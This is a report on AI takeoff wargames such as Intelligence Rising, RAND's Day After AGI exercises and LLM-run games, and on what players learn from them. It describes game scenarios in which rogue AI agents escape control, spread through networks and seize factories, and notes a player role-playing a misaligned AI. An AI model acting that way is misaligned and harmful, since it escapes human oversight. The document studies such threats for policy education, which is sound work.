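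The best choice depends on the odds that a rushed system is safe, as well as on the prize. If only half of all rushed systems were safe, a company with a careful rival could expect 5 from racing and 6 from being careful, so two careful companies would have no reason to change course. A company that expected its rival to race would still race, because it could then expect 3 instead of 1. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection to the case for an AI race between countries. That case describes a prisoner's dilemma only if racing is the better choice for each side, and the paper argues that it isn't, partly because racing increases the risks and makes opponents more likely to race.

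Formal models support the idea that a smaller prize makes companies safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, build on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which safety work slows a company down and the fastest company wins. "Enmity", written e, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. In the toy example it is 0.8, because losing to a rival costs 8 of the 10 points that a disaster would cost. If the companies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

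s = Δ / e

In this model, the safety level s is also the chance of avoiding disaster. A leader with an advantage of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If the companies have promised to give half of any winnings to good causes, and each considers such a donation 20 per cent as bad as a disaster, the promise multiplies enmity by 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.56. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.9. But the promise has to be credible, and a company that had just built transformative AI might be powerful enough to break it.

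Imperfect inspection can matter too. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), companies must complete a fixed number of steps and can go faster by ignoring safety, much as in the toy example. But the public may find out that a company ignored safety, and then its products earn nothing.

People don't always respond to the numbers as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also brought a larger immediate reward, but it increased a player's own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Contrary to the researchers' main prediction, participants were no more cautious at 90 per cent than at 60.

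Their rival's behaviour mattered more. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move if the other player had just done so. They also tended to choose it more often when behind, though that result depended on which other factors the analysis included. These comparisons were unplanned, so the results need confirmation. The experiment varied the risk but not the prize, so it doesn't test whether people stop racing when there is nothing to win. It does suggest that players may race because they have just seen someone else do it, even when the rules give them good reason to be careful.

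### What the facilitator still decides

Players' policy actions are open-ended, so the facilitator has to judge them. When an American government tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. A second roll of the same difficulty cuts a 70 per cent chance of success to 49 per cent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider full nationalisation acceptable in China but not in the West, and report that it happens more often in China in their games. The extra rolls probably account for part of that difference.

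In some games, when players agree to a treaty, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder when the players have put more effort into verification, and the facilitator judges what their inspections would have caught.

The facilitator's most important ruling is whether the final system is safe. Adler played the AI in his session, but nobody does in Intelligence Rising, so players usually don't learn whether their system is safe until the end. The facilitator weighs the safety research and precautions that went into the system, sets the odds and rolls. Not all facilitators of the 43 games handled this the same way.

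If several teams deploy a system in the same turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to end the story badly. Suppose the facilitator gives each system a 70 per cent chance of being safe. The world then survives 70 per cent of the time with one system, 49 per cent with two and 34 per cent with three. A more optimistic facilitator who chose 95 per cent would give the same three teams an 86 per cent chance, even if they played the same way.

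## What other formats are in use, and what does each leave out?

The AI Futures Project's exercise and Intelligence Rising both take an afternoon, bring together players in rival roles and need a facilitator who can judge almost any move. Other organisers have shortened the session, put everyone on the same side or used a language model as the facilitator. These changes make exercises easier to run and repeat, but leave out some things players could learn from.

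### Crisis discussions

RAND runs a large series of two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI". They are part of its Infinite Potential platform and adapt the "Day After" method behind the FlowGPT sessions. Typically, 10 to 16 players discuss a crisis that RAND wrote in advance. They all play on the same side, often as members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies.

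*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one such crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and opens the meeting. An expert then briefs the players on a cyberattack that has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. The players ask questions, argue about their options and agree on advice for the president.

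In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and are taking over factories. The players advise the president again and look back at their first answers. In some sessions, the facilitator asks them to work backwards from the crisis to what someone could have done to prevent it.

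A notetaker records which questions the players' decisions depended on and which capabilities and playbooks (response plans prepared in advance) they wished they had. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from all the runs.

In the Robot Insurgency runs, the players' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they would have treated it as an act of war and tried to pre-empt China's next move, perhaps around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would have needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They saw no way to do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

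This format takes few resources to run. Sixteen players spend a combined 32 hours on it, compared with 56 for a full session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, and they don't have to prepare. The organisers need a facilitator, someone to give the briefings and a notetaker. Nobody has to make rulings, because the second turn is already written. RAND can also give different groups nearly the same scenario and compare their answers, though Smith and colleagues made small changes between runs.

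But players never find out whether their advice would have worked. However well they handle the first turn, the AI agents have spread by the second. A newcomer could learn how confusing an AI crisis might be, but not how one decision leads to another over several years.

People with no background or interest in AI might follow the discussion just as well without preparation, but RAND's four runs didn't test this. The 50 players were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts. RAND chose the analysts for their familiarity with AI and its effects on national security. It deliberately mixed technical and non-technical policymakers, but even the non-technical ones were interested in AI.

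### What RAND's games have found

When RAND published the first report in the series in 2025, Girven, who works on the platform, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per run, that is about 13 players per run. RAND has since published several larger collections.

| Subject of the collection | Games | Period | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society, Cyber Surprise, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, Remote Control |
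| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Any game held in Europe or with a European scenario |
| Economic and societal effects | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis, Business and Civil Society |
| Societal warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Societal Warfare |

These add up to 76 games, but RAND probably counted some of them more than once. The loss-of-control collection and the economic one both include Business and Civil Society games, and their dates overlap. The European games could easily include sessions on European Energy that RAND also lists under loss of control.

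The number of different games could be as low as 37. If RAND ran each of the five loss-of-control scenarios at least once, at most 22 of those 26 games can also be in the economic collection, so the two collections contain at least 30 different games. The seven games on societal warfare used a separate scenario, which brings the minimum to 37, and all the European games could be among those 37. These collections don't include every RAND simulation, since its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page gives a total of "hundreds".

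For the loss-of-control collection, RAND asked players what they would need if social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control collapsed. The newsletter post *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarises a separate report on one of the collection's scenarios, Cyber Surprise. In six sessions, players learned that China had built an AI system that repaired the security holes American spies relied on. Many players wanted to sabotage the system or use their remaining access before it disappeared. When cyberattacks then hit American industry, players couldn't tell whether China, an AI outside its operators' control or someone else was responsible.

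Their readiness to escalate is worrying, but these players all represented the United States. Nobody played China, so no player could retaliate or offer a deal on its behalf. The same people might have been more careful if they had expected another player to respond.

The economic games covered slower changes. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, players in nearly every game warned that AI could replace whole categories of workers faster than retraining programmes could help them. They also warned that governments would collect less income tax just as more people needed support. These points are useful for a newcomer who thinks of AI risk only as rogue machines. But RAND built the scenarios around economic disruption and then asked players how to respond, so the players' warnings aren't evidence that mass unemployment is likely.

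In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits Americans' anger about job losses and unsafe AI, first with propaganda and then with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players concluded that the propaganda worked mainly because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. No one played that audience, so this is only the players' theory of public opinion. Some players were law students, who may have been closer to newcomers than most of RAND's players, but RAND doesn't report their answers separately.

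For the European collection, RAND looked for the capabilities and playbooks Europe would need against harmful effects of AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to biological threats and proposes better systems for detecting outbreaks early.

The first report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), may be the most useful for teaching, because it links an abstract disagreement to a decision. In its scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have built it already. Players gave different advice depending on what they meant by AGI and how much time they thought they had. Those who expected the first to build it to gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass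 the government's usual procedures.

### Putting a rival back in the room

Players on one committee can disagree, but none of them benefits when another loses. They can talk about race dynamics without having to trust a competitor or worry about being overtaken. If they recommend cooperating with China, they don't have to persuade anyone playing China to accept.

RAND has also designed Tsunami, a game in which players act as rival states that have to develop AGI and bring it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents the game as a way to explore how AGI might change relations between states. That makes it closer to Intelligence Rising than to a Day After exercise. It is better suited to teaching race dynamics, but it gives players less time than a crisis discussion does to examine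 a single decision.

Organisers can also combine the two. In the Institute for Security and Technology's Washington simulation, some players represented American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others represented China. They had to respond to ambiguous intelligence about an AI company that might have lost control of a system, and then to signs that China might have discovered AGI. One participant said afterwards that there was no plan for such events and that it seemed impossible to write one covering all of them. If so, the playbooks RAND's players asked for would help with some crises, but people would still have to improvise a lot.

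### Games that volunteers can run

Most teachers and student groups don't have RAND's staff, but volunteers have adapted both of the main AI games. One volunteer who had played Intelligence Rising with local effective altruism groups wrote instructions for a role-play based on it. It takes 8 to 20 players, split into four groups, and one to three facilitators. Each group has its own goals, resources and weaknesses, which it keeps secret from the others.

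The game has five rounds, each covering three years. At the start of each round, the facilitators present five to eight developments, and the groups then make deals and choose their actions. The developments in the first set have already happened or probably will within months. Later sets follow from what the groups did, and a final set shows how the story ends.

This requires almost no money for materials but a lot of effort. Over five rounds, the organisers need 25 to 40 developments, and they can write only the first five to eight in advance. The other 20 to 32 depend on the players' actions, so someone has to invent them during the session. That person must know enough about AI to make them plausible. According to the instructions, players should also have a basic understanding of AI development and the risks of AGI, so a class of complete newcomers would need an introductory lesson first.

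The organisers of the Warsaw wargame on AGI and animals were more cautious. They ran the AI Futures Project's exercise once without changes to learn how it worked. Then they wrote a scenario about animal welfare, tried it at another event and revised it before the Warsaw session. Their materials and instructions are public, so other groups can start from a tested version.

The Warsaw session lasted three hours and had four rounds. Its scenario opened in January 2029, with China introducing AI-managed farms for caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. Players took roles that matched what they knew, including governments, AI companies, meat producers, animal advocates, funders and the media. The organisers recommended that players first read a post about strategies for animal advocates.

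One episode in this game could teach a newcomer more than a general warning about automation. Animal advocates organised a strike by vegan employees of an AI company who objected to the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked at first, but it depended on the company needing their labour. Once American companies built AGI, the strikers became replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them.

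The players knew a lot about animal advocacy, but not necessarily about AI. Several teams treated a specialized tool as though it were already AGI and tried to use it for a completely different job. For example, a team might try to target a campaign with software built for developing meat substitutes. A short explanation before play might have prevented this.

The organisers noted that every run of the game ended with the United States and China moving towards war. This is weak evidence about the future, because all the runs were based on the same exercise and gave great powers a central role. The organisers said they would make players spend more of their actions on animals next time. Without such a rule, players may focus mostly on the AI race even when a game adds another subject.

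Games for larger groups make it harder to define winning. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* argues that each faction should have a clear goal, but that there is no point in awarding victory to whoever controls the most data centres when superintelligence might kill everyone. One option it gives is to set separate winning conditions for each faction and have all the humans lose if the AI meets its own. Volunteers who don't want to design such rules may prefer a ready-made game. CSER lists five versions of Intelligence Rising, including an educational board game and a free-form role-play for large groups.

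### Exercises partly run by language models

*Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI*, a post by Sentinel, a group that prepares for global emergencies, describes the work that went into an AGI wargame run by hand. Its organisers spent about a month of working hours on the rules and printouts. They had no experts to play the Chinese government, and their players forgot important possibilities. Changing the starting situation, the speed of takeoff or the odds that the AI would be aligned also took a lot of work.

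Sentinel's format is a bot called grim on the messaging service Telegram. Players join a chat and describe what they do, ask for information their characters would already have, or tell the bot to treat something as true. One language model lists possible outcomes of an action and gives each a weight, and the program uses those weights to draw one at random. Another model then turns the result into a story.

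Suppose a player warns a health minister about a new disease. The model might give a 60 per cent chance that the minister ignores the message, 30 per cent that an adviser asks for evidence and 10 per cent that the government investigates. A facilitator with dice could do the same, but the model does it within seconds and leaves a record of the odds. The odds are still a judgement, and a newcomer can't easily tell whether 10 per cent is reasonable.

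In Sentinel's sessions, people played themselves instead of presidents or chief executives. This removes one of the biggest obstacles for newcomers, since everyone knows how to play that role. Players often began by making sure they and their families were safe, and one participant in an outbreak exercise tried to reach contacts at the World Health Organization. But people who play only themselves learn less about why a government or an AI company might take a risk that looks foolish from outside.

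Sentinel hopes that automation will let people run 5 to 100 times as many serious wargames. That would help them explore more situations, but games run with the same model aren't independent of each other. If the model underestimates how quickly governments can act, for instance, it may do so in every game. Sentinel replies that people also have fixed assumptions, and that they get tired. A group that used several models and human facilitators could at least see where their rulings differed.

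*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presents Snow Globe, a system in which language models can write the scenario, play the roles, decide the results and analyse the game. People can take over any of these jobs. A short exercise about an AI incident ran in less than a minute, whereas a small group could take 20 minutes or more.

Hogan and Brennen also used the system to simulate a crisis between two invented countries. They instructed each simulated leader either to avoid war at all costs (a dove) or to put national goals first even if that meant war (a hawk), and ran each combination 20 times. Two doves went to war once, a dove and a hawk 4 times, and two hawks 14 times. No teacher could hold 60 sessions to make this comparison. But the result mostly confirms that the models followed their instructions, and Hogan and Brennen warned against taking the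 exact frequencies seriously.

The system sometimes repeated itself between moves or invented plans that players had never made. Of the small, freely available models Hogan and Brennen tried, the one that gave the best results could run on a gaming laptop, so newer models may make fewer such mistakes. But better models don't solve the main problem for teaching, which is that a game where models play every role has no human players to learn from it. Hogan and Brennen acknowledge that the chief benefit of having people play is what those people learn. A game without them may still produce ideas for analysts.

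Later uses have kept people involved. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes games in which intelligence officers try out new tools without using secret information. The system can give a player an AI assistant, play allies or opponents, and introduce new events in response to players' decisions. Such an assistant could help a newcomer who has to play a finance minister and doesn't know what one can do, though some players might copy its advice without thinking it through.

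In the free election exercise from 2025, one person chooses a role and pursues secret goals while trying to keep the public's trust. An AI runs the story, plays the other roles and scores the result, so nobody has to find a dozen players or a free afternoon. The designers doubted whether a solo game could reproduce how several people react to each other, and whether an AI should be trusted with the scoring. They suggested combining digital play with in-person sessions. The player also has no one to debrief with unless a teacher arranges it.

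Replacing only the adjudicator with AI keeps more of the group experience. Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* is a player's account of The Great Panic, a game about a zombie outbreak on ExpertTheory's Providence platform. The players led countries and negotiated with each other, while the AI decided what their moves achieved. The author, who played the United States, offered the states $3 trillion if they accepted federal authority. In the next turn, a news feed reported that the plan had run into difficulties.

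The feed grew from 7 headlines in the first turn to 14 in the second, more detail than most human facilitators could write between rounds. The hardest negotiation, though, was between human players. Russia proposed a joint laboratory in Alaska and insisted that its scientists be free to leave, but the American player wanted the final say over their travel, and two turns passed without agreement. Players in an AI game could have a very similar argument about inspectors or researchers, even with an AI adjudicator.

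Shorter AI-adjudicated games could fit into a lesson. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 14)* mentions The Great Awakening, an AI-adjudicated game for research and teaching that takes 45 to 60 minutes. A teacher would still have to watch for players who are lost and question rulings that seem wrong. This matters even more in a game about takeoff, because the language model's rulings would determine how dangerous AI is in the game.

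### Comparing the formats

The ratings for newcomers in this table are judgements based on how each format works, not on tests of what newcomers learned.

| Format | Length | Players | Rivalry between players | Adjudication | Knowledge needed | Suitability for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's exercise | About 4 hours | 8–14 | Yes | Facilitator and dice | Some reading beforehand; more for a realistic role | Good with preparation and a skilled facilitator |
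| Intelligence Rising | 4–5 hours | Usually four teams | Yes | Rules, dice and facilitator | The rules and a basic idea of the role | Good, if there is time to explain the rules |
| RAND's Day After AGI | 2 hours | 10–16 | No | None; the second turn is written in advance | No preparation, but RAND selects for experience | Good for discussing one crisis; weak on race dynamics |
| Five-round volunteer role-play | 5 rounds | 8–20 | Yes | The organisers' judgement | Basic understanding of AI and its risks | Fair, after an introductory lesson |
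| AGI and animals wargame | 3 hours | 19 in Warsaw | Yes | Facilitator | Expertise in the role; some reading | Good for people from that field, with an explanation of AGI |
| Sentinel's grim | Flexible | One or more | Little, when people play as themselves | Language models and random draws | None for the role; some to question the odds | Fair, with a guide |
| Single-player election exercise | Flexible | 1 | Only with AI characters | Language model | Little | Easy to start, but doesn't cover takeoff |
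| The Great Panic | At least 3 turns | Several countries | Yes | Language model | Briefing documents | Promising format, but needs a scenario about AI |

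## What are newcomers meant to learn?

Adler said his session was meant to help players understand the dynamics of rapid AI development and navigate them better. These are separate aims, because a player could fully explain why companies race and still make poor decisions in a race. Designers' stated aims fall into four kinds: facts, causal understanding, practical judgement and attitudes.

Few designers wrote these aims for newcomers. According to the Intelligence Rising slides, players are invited for their background in developing or regulating AI. CSER names policy teams in governments and companies, along with students of AI and technology governance, as the intended audience.

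### Four kinds of aim

The simplest aim is to teach facts. A newcomer might learn that advanced AI needs enormous computing power, that most of the best chips come from Taiwan, and that a thief who copies a finished model doesn't have to pay to train it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that people who discuss AI often underrate computing power and cybersecurity, and that their game makes it clearer how much both matter. A short talk could cover the same facts, but in a game they affect what players can do. When China blockades Taiwan, the American teams lose research capacity they were counting on and have to change their plans.

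Causal understanding means being able to explain why things happen. The main example is why companies that value safety still race. A player who runs one of these companies can discover that slowing down alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. A newcomer may otherwise assume that the companies' leaders are careless or dishonest.

Practical judgement includes deciding what to do when information is poor. Avin and colleagues wanted players to face difficult strategic choices from a position of power, with little time and no certainty. *Rehearsing the Future* compares what players gain from this to muscle memory. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* games on societal warfare, players struggled to identify who was behind an attack in time for the answer to be useful. The players in *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* didn't know how far comparable American models had progressed. RAND ran these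 games to learn from experienced people, but newcomers playing them could practise deciding what to find out first and what to do if the answer comes too late.

Attitudes are the hardest aim to assess, because a newcomer who leaves a session more worried about AI may have understood something important or may only have been frightened. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want decision makers to expect rapid change and to allow for a lot of uncertainty, even in plans for the next few years. They also hope that players become more humble about their own plans and better at seeing a situation as a rival would.

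### Learning by being overtaken

Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider Intelligence Rising similar to teaching games that use experiential learning, or learning from what one has done. The best-known theory of experiential learning was published in 1984 by the American educational theorist David Kolb. In his cycle, people have an experience, reflect on it, form a general idea and then try out that idea in a new situation.

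Suppose a player runs an AI company and spends half its research effort on safety for two rounds. A rival does no safety work and overtakes it. In the third round, the player cuts safety work to catch up. A lecturer could have described the incentive to cut safety work in one sentence, but the player has felt and acted on it.

In the debrief, the facilitator asks why the player cut the safety work. The player may realise that they cared about safety as much as before but feared what the rival would do with its lead. They might conclude that a company will slow down only if it can trust its rivals to do the same. To complete the cycle, they would have to test this idea, perhaps by proposing inspections in another game.

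The theory helps explain why designers emphasize the debrief so much. Without a debrief, the same player might decide that working on safety at all was the mistake. The theory also suggests a limit to what one session can teach, because players who form a better idea in the fourth round of a five-round game have only one round left to try it.

### How the study of 43 games worked

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues is the most detailed record of the situations players actually meet. It covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising, almost 200 hours of play, run between September 2020 and July 2024. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, with some games shared between them. All three helped design the game and co-wrote the paper.

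The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, listing the main events of the early, middle, late and final stages and ranking 11 themes, such as espionage and military threats, by how strongly they had featured. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the 43.

Alexander Saeri, the fourth author, wasn't one of the facilitators. He led what researchers call a structured elicitation, a planned procedure for drawing out what people know. He first gave each facilitator a document with the forms from their own games. Working separately, the facilitators then listed answers to three questions:

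- What do decision makers need to know about AI over the next ten years?
- Which storylines, strategies and behaviours kept recurring?
- How had running the game changed the facilitators' own views?

Finally, the three sorted their answers into groups on an online whiteboard, with Saeri leading the discussion. They put the recurring features of the games into 12 groups.

The three facilitators listed their answers separately, which made it harder for one to set the agenda for the others. But they had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. For 26 games, they had no form to check their memories against. The paper also gives few counts, so words like "usually" and "often" mostly reflect the facilitators' impressions. The study is a reasonable guide to what players are likely to run into, but it didn't test what players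 learned.

### Racing and blocs

When research was public, technology companies almost always began to race. In most games, governments joined indirectly, for example by funding companies or buying their services. In a large minority, the two states competed directly.

Companies in the games spent a lot of time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, but then put most of their own research into more capable AI and turned to safety only when a transformative system was close. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly told the team about to deploy such a system that it could wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players had known about the risks before playing.

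This result could teach newcomers a lot, because ignorance doesn't easily explain it. Players who gave speeches about safety and then deployed a risky system can ask themselves in the debrief what changed their minds. Part of the answer may be unrelated to AI, since the session was nearly over by then and a team that waited might never have found out how its story ended.

Players running China and its technology company usually sat together and planned their moves as one team, though nobody had told them to. The American government had to spend its early turns winning over its companies, which often wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation. American companies were also much more likely than Chinese ones to act without their government's knowledge. A newcomer who plays the American president and fails to get a company to cooperate may therefore learn that "the United States"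 isn't a single actor.

### Theft and cyber operations

Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in the games. Late in a game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. A successful theft in the final turn could close the research gap at once, and the victims often hadn't suspected anything. A team that puts everything into research and neglects security learns that a lead is worth little if a rival can copy it.

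The facilitators found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up armed forces. They suggested this was because teams can build cyber power in secret, while a military build-up is visible and gives others time to respond.

In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. War never improved the ending, as it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to deploy AI quickly. In about a third of the more recent games, computing power was China's main reason for acting against Taiwan, but losing access to Taiwanese chips tended to slow AI progress rather than stop it.

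### Slow government

Players are supposed to learn the value of foresight by spending a turn fixing one problem and then seeing the next one arrive. Government players tended to deal with the problem that had just appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were trying to automate large parts of the workforce. In the paper's example, global stability falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed side effects or hostile moves between the United States and China.

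Governments sometimes took strong measures on AI safety in the first turns and then moved on to other goals.

The American government also faced an election every two turns. The facilitator rolled dice to decide the result, accounting for conditions such as unemployment or foreign interference. Players often used their actions to win the election instead of governing AI. When a Republican president replaced a Democrat, the new president often abandoned earlier agreements, although this depended on how players portrayed the president. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that even American players weren't good at switching quickly between playing a president of one party and a president of the other.

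### Fragile agreements

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly. When one did, at least one party with significant research resources usually broke it in secret. Agreements that teams drafted in a hurry near the end often collapsed into cyber or military conflict within minutes.

A small oversight can also weaken an agreement. The treaty that Alphabet broke in the online game took six years of game time to negotiate, and in an early draft China promised not to hack anyone. The Chinese player left this promise out of the next draft, and the American player, who had to sign before the round ended, didn't notice. China kept building up the cyber power it later used against Alphabet. A lecturer can tell students that treaties need careful verification, but the American player had a specific mistake of their own to learn from.

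### What went differently when games ended well

In the games that ended well, states usually cooperated and often paused before anyone reached AGI or comprehensive AI services, so they had time to check whether the systems were safe. Players had the best prospects when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several years of game time and backed their agreements with strict verification. The facilitators concede that such caution may be less realistic than racing.

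Avin and colleagues noticed something similar in their earlier games. Players reached agreements more easily when they began cooperating early, or when they recognised a common threat after a serious accident or as a dangerous technology neared completion. They could even forgive earlier spying and sabotage once they saw that they needed each other.

Almost every game, including those that ended badly, had at least one strong advocate for safety. The advocate still needed rivals who would agree to slow down and some way to check that they did.

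This is meant to teach players that timing matters. A team that proposes inspections in the second round has several rounds to negotiate them, while a team that waits for the last round has a few minutes. But the study doesn't report how many games ended well or compare those games systematically with the others. Even careful teams typically needed a good dice roll at the end, so some of the successes may be due as much to luck as to early diplomacy.

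### Which lessons are contested?

Most of these lessons include both a point that people with very different views of AI could accept and a stronger claim about the future. The division in the table is a judgement, as there is no agreed list.

| Subject | Broadly accepted | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Advanced AI depends on chips that few places can make | Losing Taiwan's chips would slow AI progress but not stop it |
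| Competition | Rivalry can tempt companies to spend less on safety | The first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage |
| Theft | Powerful AI models are attractive targets for spies | Theft would decide who wins |
| Government | Regulation often comes years after a new technology | Governments will be too slow to control AI |
| Agreements | Treaties work better when each side can check on the other | The United States and China would cheat on an AI treaty |
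| Misalignment | Developers can't yet guarantee that an AI system will behave as intended | A misaligned AI would take control from humans |

People also disagree about how likely a race between the United States and China is. Intelligence Rising sets the two countries up as rivals, so players racing in the game isn't evidence that the real countries will. There is also disagreement about what to do about such a race. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted members of the Trump administration to play the game and realise that responsible AI development requires some coordination. An official who believes that the United States has to win would call this a policy position rather than a lesson. Players in RAND's *Infinite Potential* games on the economy saw that adopting AI quickly to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, but that slowing down could reduce the United States' economic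 and political influence.

Running the games made Gruetzemacher and colleagues more worried that an AI race could lead to war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. In their games, players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. But most of the people playing China were Europeans or Americans, and the facilitators doubt that players who feel confident in a role always portray it accurately. A newcomer could easily mistake these players' ideas about China for knowledge of how its government would behave.

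Newcomers can learn from both the AI Futures Project's exercise and Intelligence Rising how people might lose control if an AI were misaligned and they failed to notice. They cannot learn from either game how likely that is, because dice help decide how dangerous the AI is. Experts also disagree widely about the risk, so a teacher can reasonably expect newcomers to explain how a takeover might happen, but not to agree on its probability.

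## What is known about what players actually learn?

Nobody appears to have published a study that tested players of an AI takeoff exercise before and after a session. The direct evidence is limited to facilitators' observations and some players' written accounts of their own games. Researchers have measured learning more carefully in games on other subjects, especially climate change, and those results give some idea of what a session about AI could achieve.

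### What the facilitators noticed

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who ran the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, report that players can change their beliefs a great deal, which the team hadn't expected at the start. They think that playing through a concrete route from the present to a very different world often conveys the scale and speed of possible change better than an abstract discussion, and that it lets professionals talk about possibilities that might sound too speculative at work.

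The facilitators also noticed that many players became humbler about planning after rivals with different aims wrecked their plans, and that players who arrived with firm ideas about the pace of AI progress came to appreciate how uncertain it is. Taking on an unfamiliar role also seemed to help players understand why a government or company behaves as it does.

The facilitators describe all of this as impressions from talking to players during and right after games. This is weak evidence, because players who have just spent an afternoon with a facilitator may be excited, or too polite to say they learned little. The facilitators also designed the game and received fees for some of the sessions. Their impressions come only from the day of the game, so they can't show whether players still held any new beliefs a month later.

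The facilitators observed that players mostly worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first couple of turns, and usually turned to catastrophic risks later. They see this as a sign that the game broadens players' view of what AI could do. But the technology tree offers more dangerous systems as the game goes on, so players have to pay attention to them whether or not their views have changed. Someone may talk about AGI in the fifth turn because a rival is about to build it, and then go home as worried about privacy as before. To find out whether the game changes players' views, a researcher would have to ask them outside the game which risks they consider most serious.

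It can also be hard to say what counts as learning. For example, players often rejected a future in which a single company becomes rich enough to control what happens to everyone else. The facilitators discuss this resistance under the heading of misconceptions and cite the East India Company as a precedent, though they accept that the players may have been realistic about markets. If a player dropped the objection during a game, a facilitator and an economist who shared the objection might disagree about whether the change was progress or a mistake.

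When the facilitators published these impressions in February 2025, they said a separate study was using surveys and interviews to assess the game's influence on players more rigorously. A web search for Lara Mani, who contributed to the online version, didn't turn up the results, but they could have appeared under a colleague's name.

### What players say about their own games

Adler wrote in the title of his account that the simulation had changed how he thought about AI risk. He writes that his role gave him an interesting perspective on what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. A newcomer could gain a similar perspective from the same role, but wouldn't learn how a real AI behaves, because the player has to invent the AI's plans. As an AI researcher, Adler also had a lot of knowledge to help him make sense of the experience.

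The players of the online game in which Alphabet broke a treaty wrote in more detail about what they learned. The American player who had two minutes to respond and did nothing wrote that they had never before felt so vividly how such a mistake could end in disaster. The American team also learned that a treaty binds only those who sign it. They thought they had halted AI research until the facilitator explained that companies outside the agreement were still working on more capable systems.

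China's player drew a harsher lesson, that political actors who seize opportunities and hide some of their intentions can get the better of those who are open about meaning well. The American player, by contrast, regretted not having tried harder to keep the agreement alive. Both could honestly have said yes if a facilitator had asked whether they had learned something. China's player had played before and thought this was a little unfair to the others, so the secretive strategy may have succeeded partly because that player knew the rules.

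Interviews can reach people who would never write about their game, including those it didn't impress. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences describes interviews with players of a megagame, a role-playing game with many teams and opposing goals. Interviewees used the word "chaos", though not always as a complaint, and participants said that playing a role helped them understand opposing viewpoints. One interviewee suggested that it is easy to compromise your morals when there are material goals to achieve. This could also describe players of Intelligence Rising who argued for safety and then deployed a risky system. But these are players' own judgements of what they understood. A stricter test would ask them to explain an opponent's position and have someone who holds it judge whether the explanation is accurate.

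### How few of the players were newcomers

At least 39 of the 43 recorded games of Intelligence Rising included people working or training in AI or its governance, so at most four games, and possibly none, consisted entirely of newcomers. Games outside conferences usually had 8 to 12 players, so four typical games would have had 32 to 48 players in total.

How the team recruited players explains much of this. Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, mostly in circles already interested in AI strategy and risk. All five conference games were at effective altruism conferences, where many people know about these risks and some work on them full-time. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players also tended to be younger, better educated, more affluent, and from Europe or North America. Nearly half of the games took place in the United Kingdom.

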